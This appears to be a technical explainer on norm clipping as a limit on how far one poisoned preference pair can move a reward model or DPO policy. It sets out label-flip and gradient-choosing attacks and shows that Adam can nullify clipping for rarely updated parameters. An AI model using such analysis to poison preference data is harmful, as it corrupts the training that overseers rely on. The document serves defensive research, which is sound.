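# Norm clipping as a limit on how far one poisoned example can move a reward model or policy

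## What is norm clipping, and how does one example reach a reward model or policy?

Norm clipping limits the length of a vector to a chosen radius C. It leaves the vector unchanged if its length is at most C, and otherwise scales it down to length C without changing its direction. Engineers mostly apply it to gradients, the vectors used to update a neural network's parameters during training. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as almost standard in the training of large language models.

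Norm clipping began as a fix for unstable training. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that process a sequence one step at a time, whose gradients can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. A single oversized gradient can undo what such a network has learned, so they scaled down any gradient whose norm exceeded a threshold. Four years later, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used the same formula to limit how much any one training record could contribute, as part of a method for keeping a finished model from revealing its records. Such a limit also seems to restrict the damage one bad record can do, which is why clipping has drawn interest as a defence against poisoned examples, training examples that an attacker has added, replaced or relabelled.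 In language models, the natural targets are the reward model and the policy, because that is where human judgements enter the training.

### Gradients, steps and batches

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function measures how badly the network does on one example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

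Computing this over all N examples in the dataset at every step would be slow. The usual procedure draws a random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes one step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example i, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Over a run of T steps, each example appears E times.

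*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker who can add training data but cannot change the code can affect training only through this sum. The example adds its own gradient to the average. It also has an indirect effect, because once it has moved the parameters, the gradient of every later honest example is computed at slightly different parameter values. The influence of an example includes both effects. It is the difference between the model trained with the example and the model trained without it, or with another example in its place.

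### From a preference pair to a reward model

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article. Response A is accurate, response B contains an invented quotation, and a human labeller picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair.

A reward model turns a large collection of such pairs into a scoring function r(x, y), which gives a number to any response y to a prompt x. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs a single score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons. Under it, the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_c$ (chosen) to response $y_r$ (rejected) depends only on the gap between their scores:

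$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label it got:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model already scores A two points above B, it gives the honest label a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Flip the label and the probability drops to 0.12, with a loss of 2.13. The gradient changes too. Writing Δ for the score gap in favour of the response marked as chosen, it is

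$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The first factor is 0.12 for the honest label and 0.88 for the flipped one. So a flipped label on a pair the model had already learned produces a gradient a little over seven times as large as the honest label would, in exactly the opposite direction. The first factor can never exceed 1, but the second, the difference between two score gradients, has no upper bound in a general neural network, so it is the factor a gradient clip would have to limit.

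According to Lambert, developers most commonly train reward models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. In that case E = 1, and a poisoned pair contributes directly only once.

### From a reward model to a policy

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to a prompt. The second stage adjusts it towards responses with high scores while holding it near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

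$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The KL weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it trained on, and an unconstrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT, the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), was trained with this procedure, with a KL penalty at every token.

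The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Raising one response's score by β multiplies its odds against any other response by e, about 2.7. With β = 0.1, a tenth of a point is enough for that.

In this two-stage procedure, the policy is never trained on the preference pair itself. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the gradients come from those responses. A poisoned pair therefore affects the policy only through distorted scores. Clipping gradients in the second stage cannot single out the pair, because it has no gradient of its own there. Any cap on that pair has to be applied while the reward model is training.

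### How DPO merges the two stages

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward. Write h(x, y) for the log-ratio of a response: the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives it. For the optimal policy,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

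The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio for the policy with parameters θ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

The gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta w\,\nabla_\theta\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]$, where the weight $w$ again lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the policy ranks the pair opposite to the label. A poisoned pair contributes directly to the policy's gradient, so clipping the pair's gradient limits that contribution. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

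DPO's loss rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses. In practice, the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected one falling further. Lambert reports a conjecture that the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the dataset. If so, the damage from one poisoned pair may extend beyond the two responses it contains.

### The clipping rule

Written out, norm clipping at radius C is

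$$\text{clip}_C(v) = v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|v\|}\right)$$

where ‖v‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length (a zero vector stays zero). Take v = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so clipping to radius 1 multiplies it by 1/5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). At radius 10 nothing happens. An older variant, from Mikolov's doctoral thesis, cuts each entry separately; capping both entries at 1 turns (3, 4) into (1, 1), which points somewhere else. Pascanu and colleagues chose rescaling because the shortened step still goes downhill on the current batch, although they found that the two variants behaved similarly in practice.

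There are three vectors one might clip:

- The gradient of an example. The cap then applies to that example's direct contribution to a step, provided the clipping comes before the averaging. Ordinary training usually clips afterwards, as Abadi and colleagues note.
- The feature vector ψ(x, y), by which a linear model represents a prompt and a response. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, which is just what clipping at radius 1 would enforce.
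- The model's output vector, for instance the raw scores that a policy gives to every possible next token. A reward model outputs a single number, so there the rule simply cuts the score off at −C and C.

Gradient clipping affects training but doesn't change the model's architecture, whereas clipping features or outputs becomes part of the function the model computes. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the smallest number such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Norm clipping in Euclidean space is non-expansive, meaning its L is at most 1, so adding it after a function never raises that function's Lipschitz constant. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a trained model's outputs can differ between two inputs, but it doesn't by itself limit how much the model can change if one training example changes and the whole model is retrained.

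Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, also has a "clip", and it is a different operation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of an action (for a language model, typically a token) and maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

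where the advantage A estimates how much better than expected the action turned out. With ε = 0.2 the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If A is positive and ρ has already passed 1.2, the objective is flat and that term's gradient is zero. If A is positive and ρ has fallen below 0.8, the gradient comes through at full length. The operation thus switches some gradients off and shortens none of them. Nor does it fence in the policy: *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that it limits the objective's incentive, while the ratio and the KL divergence can still go beyond the range.

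### What the attacker can change

"One poisoned example" covers several situations, and a bound for one of them need not hold for the others.

- A flipped label. The attacker marks the summary with the invented quotation as the preferred one. The texts stay as they were, and so does N. Yang and colleagues observe that this attacker is confined to comparisons that already exist in the dataset.
- A slightly altered example. The attacker edits an existing example within a fixed limit, usually a norm on the change in its features or label. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses the term "bounded" for such attacks. With text the limit is harder to interpret, since swapping a few words is a small edit on the page and possibly a large one in feature space.
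- An arbitrary replacement. One example disappears and anything at all takes its place: new prompt, new responses, new label. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, include unbounded manipulation of inputs and labels in their analysis.
- An added example. The attacker writes a fresh pair and the dataset grows to N + 1. This matches the comparison in the privacy definition that Abadi and colleagues use, where two datasets differ by one record that is present in the first and absent from the second.

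A guarantee against arbitrary replacement also covers the flip and the small edit, which are special cases of it, but the bound is usually looser. Work on guarantees also tends to assume a well-informed attacker. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, the attacker knows the architecture, the initial parameters, the data and the training settings.

An example mislabelled by mistake can look identical in the dataset to one an attacker flipped, but the attacker chooses which examples to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) contrasts random annotation errors with flips picked to steer the policy towards a particular target.

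### What there is to bound

The distance between two sets of parameters is the easiest quantity to measure, since a training step changes the parameters directly. But changes in the model's outputs usually matter more. For a reward model, this is how far the score of a given response moves, and for a policy, how far the probabilities of its responses move.

These three can change by very different amounts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so scores can change a lot without affecting behaviour. But when β is small, a slight change in the gap between two scores shifts the policy's probabilities a lot. Yang and colleagues therefore give separate bounds for the gradient, the parameters and the KL divergence between the attacked and clean policies in their work on robust DPO.

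Some early evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on 10,800 small pictures of dresses and coats, plus 100 poisoned pictures in which they had laid a coat over a dress and kept the label "dress". The gradients of the poisoned pictures were longer than those of the clean ones and pointed in a different direction. Norm clipping can remove the difference in length, but it doesn't change the direction. This leaves open how far a cap on length limits the change in the parameters, the rewards and the policy's probabilities.

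## Why does clipping to a norm ball not increase the Lipschitz constant?

Let u be the gradient from an honest example and v the gradient from a poisoned one. In Euclidean space, clip(u) and clip(v) are never further apart than u and v. Capping the length of each gradient doesn't by itself guarantee this, and if clipping could move gradients further apart, a small edit to an example might do more damage with clipping than without it. Because distances never grow, clipping does not increase a function's Lipschitz constant, and in some cases it lowers it, though mathematicians sometimes say loosely that clipping "preserves" the constant.

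### Clipping finds the nearest point of a ball

The vectors of length at most C form a solid ball around zero. *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (Kong and Ribero, 2024) defines gradient clipping as orthogonal projection onto this ball, which replaces a vector with the nearest point in the ball. The documentation for Optax, an open-source library of training algorithms, also defines its Euclidean-ball projection as finding the nearest point.

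This agrees with the rescaling formula. Suppose v is longer than C, and let y be any point of the ball. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|v-y\| \;\ge\; \|v\|-\|y\| \;\ge\; \|v\|-C$$

The rescaled vector Cv/‖v‖ lies at a distance of exactly ‖v‖ − C from v, so no point of the ball is nearer.

The proof needs one property of the ball, convexity: the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

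### The proof

Write p for clip(v), and let z be any other point of the ball. Start at p and move a small fraction t of the way towards z. Convexity keeps the new point in the ball, so it cannot be nearer to v than p is:

$$\|v-p\|^2 \;\le\; \|v-p-t(z-p)\|^2 \;=\; \|v-p\|^2 - 2t\,\langle v-p,\,z-p\rangle + t^2\|z-p\|^2$$

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Cancel ‖v − p‖² on both sides, divide by t, and let t shrink to zero. What remains is the projection inequality:

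$$\langle v-p,\; z-p\rangle \le 0$$

Geometrically, the arrow from p to v makes at least a right angle with the arrow from p to any point of the ball. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) derives the inequality this way, then applies it twice to complete the proof.

Let p = clip(u) and q = clip(v). Both lie in the ball, so each can play the part of z for the other:

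$$\langle u-p,\; q-p\rangle \le 0, \qquad \langle v-q,\; p-q\rangle \le 0$$

Adding the two and rearranging gives

$$\|p-q\|^2 \;\le\; \langle u-v,\; p-q\rangle \;\le\; \|u-v\|\,\|p-q\|$$

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which states that an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. If p = q there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, dividing by ‖p − q‖ leaves ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖, so clipping is non-expansive.

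The argument also works for a cube or any other closed convex set, because it doesn't depend on the ball being round. *Asymptotics of constrained $M$-estimation under convexity* (2025) proves the result for every norm that comes from an inner product, including norms that weight some coordinates more heavily than others. The only condition is that the same norm is used to find the nearest point and to measure distances.

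How much the clip shrinks a distance depends on where the vectors lie. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1.41 apart, and clipping to radius 1 reduces that distance to 0.28. Clipping sends (3, 4) and (6, 8), which are 5 apart, to the same point. Two vectors already inside the ball don't move, so the distance between them is unchanged and the Lipschitz constant of the clip is exactly 1.

Now put the clip after a function f with Lipschitz constant L:

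$$\|\text{clip}(f(x))-\text{clip}(f(y))\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(y)\| \;\le\; L\,\|x-y\|$$

The clipped function therefore has a constant of at most L. Whether clipping lowers the constant depends on f. For example, f(x) = (5 cos x, 5 sin x) traces a circle of radius 5 and has constant 5. Clipping at radius 1 turns it into a circle of radius 1, with constant 1. But f(x) = (5x, 0) keeps its constant of 5, because its outputs near x = 0 are already inside the ball and clipping leaves them unchanged. If f has no finite constant because it jumps from one value to another inside the ball, the clipped function makes the same jump and has no finite constant either.

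### The norm matters

The max norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, and it does not come from an inner product. Rescaling to this norm's unit ball leaves (1, 1) unchanged, since its largest entry is 1, but divides (1.1, 0.9) by 1.1, giving (1, 0.818). The two vectors are 0.1 apart in the max norm before rescaling and about 0.18 apart after.

With a general small ε in place of 0.1, the distance grows from ε to 2ε/(1 + ε), and the factor approaches 2 as ε goes to zero. Rieffel, in *Lipschitz extension constants equal projection constants*, uses essentially this pair to show that rescaling has Lipschitz constant 2 in the max norm. He also proves that no norm gives a larger constant. Suppose w lies in the unit ball and v outside it. Shortening v to length 1 moves it by ‖v‖ − 1, which is at most ‖v‖ − ‖w‖ and so at most ‖v − w‖. The shortened v is then at most 2‖v −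 w‖ from w. If both vectors lie outside, dividing both by the shorter length puts one on the surface without increasing the distance between them or changing what either rescales to, so the previous argument applies.

The rescaling map is called the radial projection. Kim and Xu (1998), in *Some Hilbert Space Characterizations and Banach Space Inequalities*, restate a theorem from De Figueiredo and Karlovitz's *On the Radial Projection in Normed Spaces* (1967) that in three or more dimensions, the radial projection onto the unit ball is non-expansive only if the norm comes from an inner product. Neural network gradients have far more than three entries, so clipping them is non-expansive only under the Euclidean norm and its reweighted versions. Thele (1974), in *Some results on the radial projection in Banach spaces*, showed that the Lipschitz constant is strictly below 2 exactly when the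 space is "uniformly nonsquare", which means roughly that no two-dimensional slice of the unit ball comes arbitrarily close to a parallelogram. In two dimensions, the max norm and the norm that adds up absolute values both have a square unit ball, so rescaling has a factor of 2 under either.

Clipping coordinate by coordinate avoids the problem. It sends (1.1, 0.9) to (1, 0.9), which is still 0.1 from (1, 1). The difference in each entry can't grow, so the largest difference can't grow either. The map is also non-expansive in the Euclidean norm, because it is the Euclidean projection onto a cube. However, it can change the vector's direction, and it only weakly limits total length. With a cap of c on each of d entries, the Euclidean length can still reach c√d, which is about 31,600c for a model with a billion parameters.

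Euclidean clipping can increase the Lipschitz constant if distances are measured in another norm. For example, a vector with one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1 has Euclidean length √200, about 14.1. Raising the hundred small entries to 1.1 changes the vector by 0.1 in the max norm. Clipping at Euclidean radius √200 leaves the original vector unchanged but shrinks the edited one by about 5%, so its large entry drops from 10 to 9.51. The max-norm distance between the two vectors rises from 0.1 to 0.49, although the Euclidean distance falls. A proof that clips in one norm and measures distance in another has to account for such increases.

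### Clipping is not normalising

Normalising rescales every vector, including short ones, to the same length. *Stability and Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Clipping* (2021) describes it as closely related to clipping, since both control how long a training step can be. The difference matters for poisoning because normalising projects onto the surface of the ball, which is not convex, so the proof above doesn't apply.

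*On Quasi-inversions* (2012) gives a sharp bound for normalising to length 1:

$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|u-v\|}{\|u\|+\|v\|}$$

The two sides are equal when u and v have the same length. Normalising therefore makes two vectors of length 0.001 a thousand times as far apart. For example, (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) go from 0.002 apart to 2 apart. The factor grows without limit as the vectors get shorter, so normalising has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero.

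Short gradients are common in reward-model training because the factor 1 − σ(Δ) is close to zero for pairs the model has already learned. Clipping leaves these gradients unchanged, but normalising scales them up to length C, so a tiny edit that reverses a gradient's direction would have the largest effect the method allows. If an attacker can replace the whole example, the two methods have the same worst case, because both limit every vector to length C.

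### Two Lipschitz constants

A gradient g(z, θ) depends on the example z and on the parameters θ, so "the gradient is Lipschitz" can mean two different things. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, who study models whose deployment changes the data they later see, give each meaning its own constant. In this notation they are

$$\|g(z,\theta)-g(z',\theta)\| \le L_z\,\|z-z'\|, \qquad \|g(z,\theta)-g(z,\theta')\| \le L_\theta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

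The data constant $L_z$ limits how much a small edit to an example changes its gradient when the model is fixed. The parameter constant $L_\theta$ limits how much a small change to the model changes the gradient when the example is fixed. Clipping the gradient does not increase either constant.

The gradient's Lipschitz constant in the parameters can differ greatly from its Lipschitz constant in the data. Suppose a linear reward model r = ⟨θ, ψ⟩ has feature vectors of length at most 1, and let d be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Then d has length at most 2, and the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −(1 − σ(⟨θ, d⟩)) d. Differentiating the gradient with respect to θ gives $L_\theta$ ≤ ‖d‖²/4 ≤ 1 for any parameters. Differentiating it with respect to d gives a data constant of at most 1 + ‖θ‖/2, a bound that grows with the parameters. Limiting how strongly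 nearby models diverge therefore does not limit how strongly the gradient reacts to an edited example.

For neural networks, either constant may be huge or may not exist. ReLU units, which are common in these networks, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. When an edit switches such a unit on, the gradient for its weights can jump. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, observe that constants like $L_\theta$ are inevitably large when all of a network's weights are treated as one long vector. They also relax the requirement, letting the gradient change by up to L‖θ − θ′‖^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. This allows gradients such as |x|^(1/3), which is infinitely steep at zero, but not jumps. Even where $L_\theta$ is finite, clipped gradient steps can increase the distance between two models' weights.

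### What clipping adds: the limit min(Lδ, 2C)

Suppose an attacker edits an example from z to z′, a change of size δ, while the parameters stay the same. Write L for the data constant. Since clipping is non-expansive, the two clipped gradients differ by at most Lδ. They also both lie in a ball of radius C, and no two points of that ball are more than 2C apart. Both limits hold at once:

$$\big\|\text{clip}_C(g(z',\theta))-\text{clip}_C(g(z,\theta))\big\| \;\le\; \min(L\delta,\; 2C)$$

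With L = 5 and C = 1, an edit of size 0.1 changes the clipped gradient by at most 0.5. An edit of size 0.4 or larger changes it by at most 2.

No one can prove a limit smaller than min(Lδ, 2C) from L, δ and C alone. If the example is a single number z with gradient Lz, and the attacker moves it from −δ/2 to δ/2, the clipped gradients differ by exactly that amount.

For a small edit of size δ, the gradient can change by at most Lδ. This bound holds even without clipping, because it reflects how smoothly the loss depends on the data. Clipping does not weaken it, and once δ exceeds 2C/L, clipping gives a tighter bound of 2C. A smaller C makes the tighter bound apply to smaller edits, but it also shortens more of the gradients from honest examples. If the gradient jumps, so that L is infinite, 2C is the only bound left. Text also has only the 2C bound to rely on whenever swapping one word moves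 the features by more than 2C/L.

If an example can be replaced with any other, Lδ gives no useful bound, because δ has no limit. The only useful bound is the cap of 2C, which doesn't require the network to be smooth.

Flipping a label can be enough to produce the largest difference that clipping allows between two gradients, which is 2C. Suppose that in the earlier summary pair, with its two-point score gap, the difference between the two score gradients has length 10. The gradient then has length 1.2 with the original label and 8.8 with the flipped one. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so they are 10 apart. After clipping at C = 1, both have length 1 and they are 2 apart. Clipping has removed four-fifths of the difference, but an attacker who could rewrite the prompt and both responses could not make this one change any larger.

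The limit assumes that both gradients come from the same model. Once the poisoned example has moved the parameters from θ to θ′, both constants enter:

$$\big\|\text{clip}_C(g(z',\theta'))-\text{clip}_C(g(z,\theta))\big\| \;\le\; \min\big(L_z\,\delta + L_\theta\,\|\theta'-\theta\|,\; 2C\big)$$

For an example the attacker didn't change, δ is zero, but the clipped gradient can still change by up to $L_\theta$‖θ′ − θ‖, again capped at 2C.

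## How much can one example change a single training step?

Take one step of plain gradient descent from parameters θ, with a batch of B examples and per-example clipping at radius C. Now swap one example in the batch for a poisoned one. The other B − 1 clipped gradients come from the same model and the same data as before, so they cancel when the two updates are compared:

$$\|\theta_{\text{next}}-\theta'_{\text{next}}\| \;=\; \frac{\eta}{B}\,\big\|\text{clip}_C(g)-\text{clip}_C(g')\big\| \;\le\; \frac{2\eta C}{B}$$

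By the 2C cap from earlier, swapping one example moves the parameters by at most 2ηC/B in a single step. With learning rate η = 0.01, clipping norm C = 1 and batch size B = 64, that is about 0.0003. If the attacker adds an example instead and the code still divides by B, the bound halves to ηC/B.

The cancellation requires each gradient to depend only on its own example. Batch normalisation layers break this condition because they rescale every example using statistics of the whole batch, so one strange example changes all the other gradients. Language models normally avoid these layers. Dividing the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch causes a milder problem, because a very long poisoned response raises the divisor and shrinks the contribution of every clean example.

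The bound limits the size of the poisoned example's contribution, not its share of the step. If the clean examples' gradients nearly cancel, a contribution of C/B can still make up most of the step.

### Clipping after averaging

Most fine-tuning code clips later than this. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the training loop of the widely used Transformers library, computes the whole gradient, then clips its norm to a default radius of 1.0 before taking the step. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) likewise clips the global norm, at 0.5, when training models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. This is batch clipping, which limits the whole step to ηC but allows one example to determine all of it. Replacing one example can therefore change the step by as much as 2ηC, with no division by B.

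Suppose 63 honest gradients of length 0.1 all point along the first axis, and one poisoned gradient of length 100 points along the second. Their average is (0.098, 1.56), which has length 1.57. Batch clipping to length 1 scales this to (0.063, 0.998), so the step is nearly all poison. The clip also shortens the honest part by more than a third, because it scales the whole average by the same factor. A poisoned gradient of length 1,000 would reduce the honest part to 0.006.

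Per-example clipping to 1 leaves the honest gradients alone and cuts the poisoned one from 100 to 1. The average is then (0.098, 0.016).

Clipping each micro-batch's average gradient falls between clipping every example's gradient and clipping the whole batch's average. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the code splits it into micro-batches and accumulates their gradients before taking a step. It could clip each micro-batch's average before adding it to the total. With K micro-batches of equal size, one example affects only one of the K clipped vectors, so it can change the step by at most 2ηC/K.

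| Where the clip is applied (C = 1) | Honest part | Poisoned part | Most that one replacement can move the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.098 | 1.56 | no limit |
| After averaging all 64 | 0.063 | 0.998 | 2η |
| On each of 8 micro-batches | 0.088 | 0.125 | 2η/8 |
| On each example | 0.098 | 0.016 | 2η/64 |

Batch clipping may also have no effect. The flipped summary pair from earlier had a gradient of length 8.8. If it replaces the poisoned gradient above, it adds 8.8/64 ≈ 0.14 to the average, more than the 63 honest examples combined. But the average has length 0.17, well below the threshold of 1, so batch clipping leaves it unchanged. Per-example clipping would cut the 0.14 to 0.016.

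Fine-tuning makes this imbalance more likely. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned gradients stood out more when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients were already small.

The main reason engineers don't clip every example is the extra computation. The usual algorithm for computing gradients returns only their sum over the batch, so measuring the length of each example's gradient takes more work. According to Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, this has so far confined per-example clipping to differential privacy, which adds noise after clipping. They think newer ways of computing the lengths make it practical for wider use. In their experiments, an image classifier trained better with per-example clipping than with batch clipping, even after they counted the extra computing time. With a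 small GPT-2 language model, they found that clipping each micro-batch's gradient could work better than the common practice of clipping once after combining them, with almost no extra computation.

They aimed to cope with naturally occurring extreme gradients, though, and their radius isn't constant. It rises with an example's position in the batch, by up to a factor of eight between the first and the 64th example when they assume the noise has finite variance, and faster when they assume heavier-tailed noise. A poisoned example in last place would have the loosest cap.

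### An attacker who chooses the gradient

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compares clipping before and after aggregation for a stronger attacker. Part of the paper concerns federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, send gradients to a server that adds them up. A malicious client can send any vector.

Without clipping, one malicious client can control the update completely by sending the total the attacker wants minus the sum of everyone else's gradients. If the server clips the total afterwards, the update can't be longer than C, but that client still picks its direction, even among a hundred clients. If the server instead clips each client's gradient before summing, the combined contribution of M malicious clients can't be longer than MC, so the attacker needs more clients to raise that limit.

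Someone who poisons preference data has less control than the analysis assumes, because they must find texts that produce the gradient they want and usually can't see the rest of the batch. The analysis therefore gives a worst case for batch clipping, and an ordinary flipped label may have a much smaller effect.

Pang and colleagues applied clipping after aggregation in their experiments. They took an image classifier with 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and updated it once on a poisoned batch with the loss multiplied by fifty. Without clipping, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. With clipping, it fell to 72% at radius 10 and stayed at 83% at radius 1. Clipping the whole batch at a small enough radius can therefore protect against one bad step, because it keeps every step short.

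The protection was weaker when the attackers first spent 1,000 steps preparing the model. At radius 10, accuracy was 82% after the preparation, but a single update on an entirely clean batch reduced it to 28%. In the corresponding test at radius 1, accuracy after the update was 70%. Clipping limits each step separately, so changes can still add up over many steps.

### Why Adam weakens the bound

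The bound 2ηC/B applies to plain gradient descent. Language models are mostly trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or its close variant AdamW, the default in Hugging Face's trainer. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Below, g is the gradient's entry for one parameter, after any clipping and averaging.

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

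The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 (neither is related to the KL weight β). ε, normally 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba also correct both averages for starting at zero, which matters mainly early in training.

If every gradient becomes ten times as long, Adam's m and √v both grow tenfold, so the step hardly changes. Kingma and Ba count this as an advantage of Adam, but it is a problem for a defence that works by limiting gradient length.

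Consider a parameter that clean data has never touched, so that m and v are both zero. A poisoned example arrives and leaves a gradient g there. Now m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², and the parameter moves by

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001}\,|g|} \approx 3.2\,\eta$$

The size of g has cancelled, and the radius C has gone with it. The parameter also keeps moving after the poisoned example has left the batch, because m takes time to fade. After k further steps with no gradient, the step size is

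$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{k} \approx 3.16\,\eta \times 0.9005^{\,k}$$

These steps all go in the same direction. Their sum is 3.16/(1 − 0.9005), or about 32 learning rates. Under plain gradient descent with C = 1 and B = 64, the same example could move the parameter by at most 1/64 of a learning rate. (The comparison exaggerates the practical difference somewhat, since the two methods use learning rates of different sizes.)

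At the default learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a move of 32 learning rates is 0.0016. Miahi and Belilovsky measured the weights of five language models and found median sizes between about 0.010 and 0.018 (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026), so the move would be roughly 9 to 16% of a typical weight.

The calculation has several conditions:

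- Clean data must leave the parameter alone, both before the poisoned example and for a few dozen steps after it. A plausible case is the embedding of a rare token, meaning the list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. If the token appears in only one preference pair, the other pairs give its embedding no gradient in a reward model. In a policy that uses the same table to predict the next token, ordinary examples touch every row and the condition fails.
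- Training must have run for a few thousand steps. Because of the correction for starting at zero, a poisoned example at step 100 moves the parameter by about 1 learning rate at once and about 10 in total. Many fine-tuning runs are short enough for this to matter.
- The gradient must be large enough for ε to be negligible, which here means well above 3 × 10⁻⁷. Spread a poisoned gradient of length 1 evenly over a billion parameters in a batch of 64, and each entry is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The first step is then 1.9 learning rates. Make C a hundred times smaller and it drops to 0.05, so C does matter at that extreme.
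- The learning rate must stay roughly constant, and there must be no weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.

Most parameters don't meet the first condition. When Miahi and Belilovsky fine-tuned models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, about 99% of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step. Long periods without a gradient are therefore unlikely for most of the network, at least in that kind of training. The remaining 1% of a seven-billion-parameter model is 70 million parameters, but a parameter with no gradient at one step may well get one at the next.

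Clipping recovers some of its effect on a parameter that regularly receives gradients from honest examples. Let s be the typical size of those gradients, so v is about s². If a poisoned contribution a isn't many times larger than s, it changes the first step by about 0.1ηa/s and the total movement by about ηa/s. Per-example clipping with radius C keeps a below C/B. But both changes depend on the ratio a/s, so lowering C helps only if it shortens the poisoned gradient more than the honest ones.

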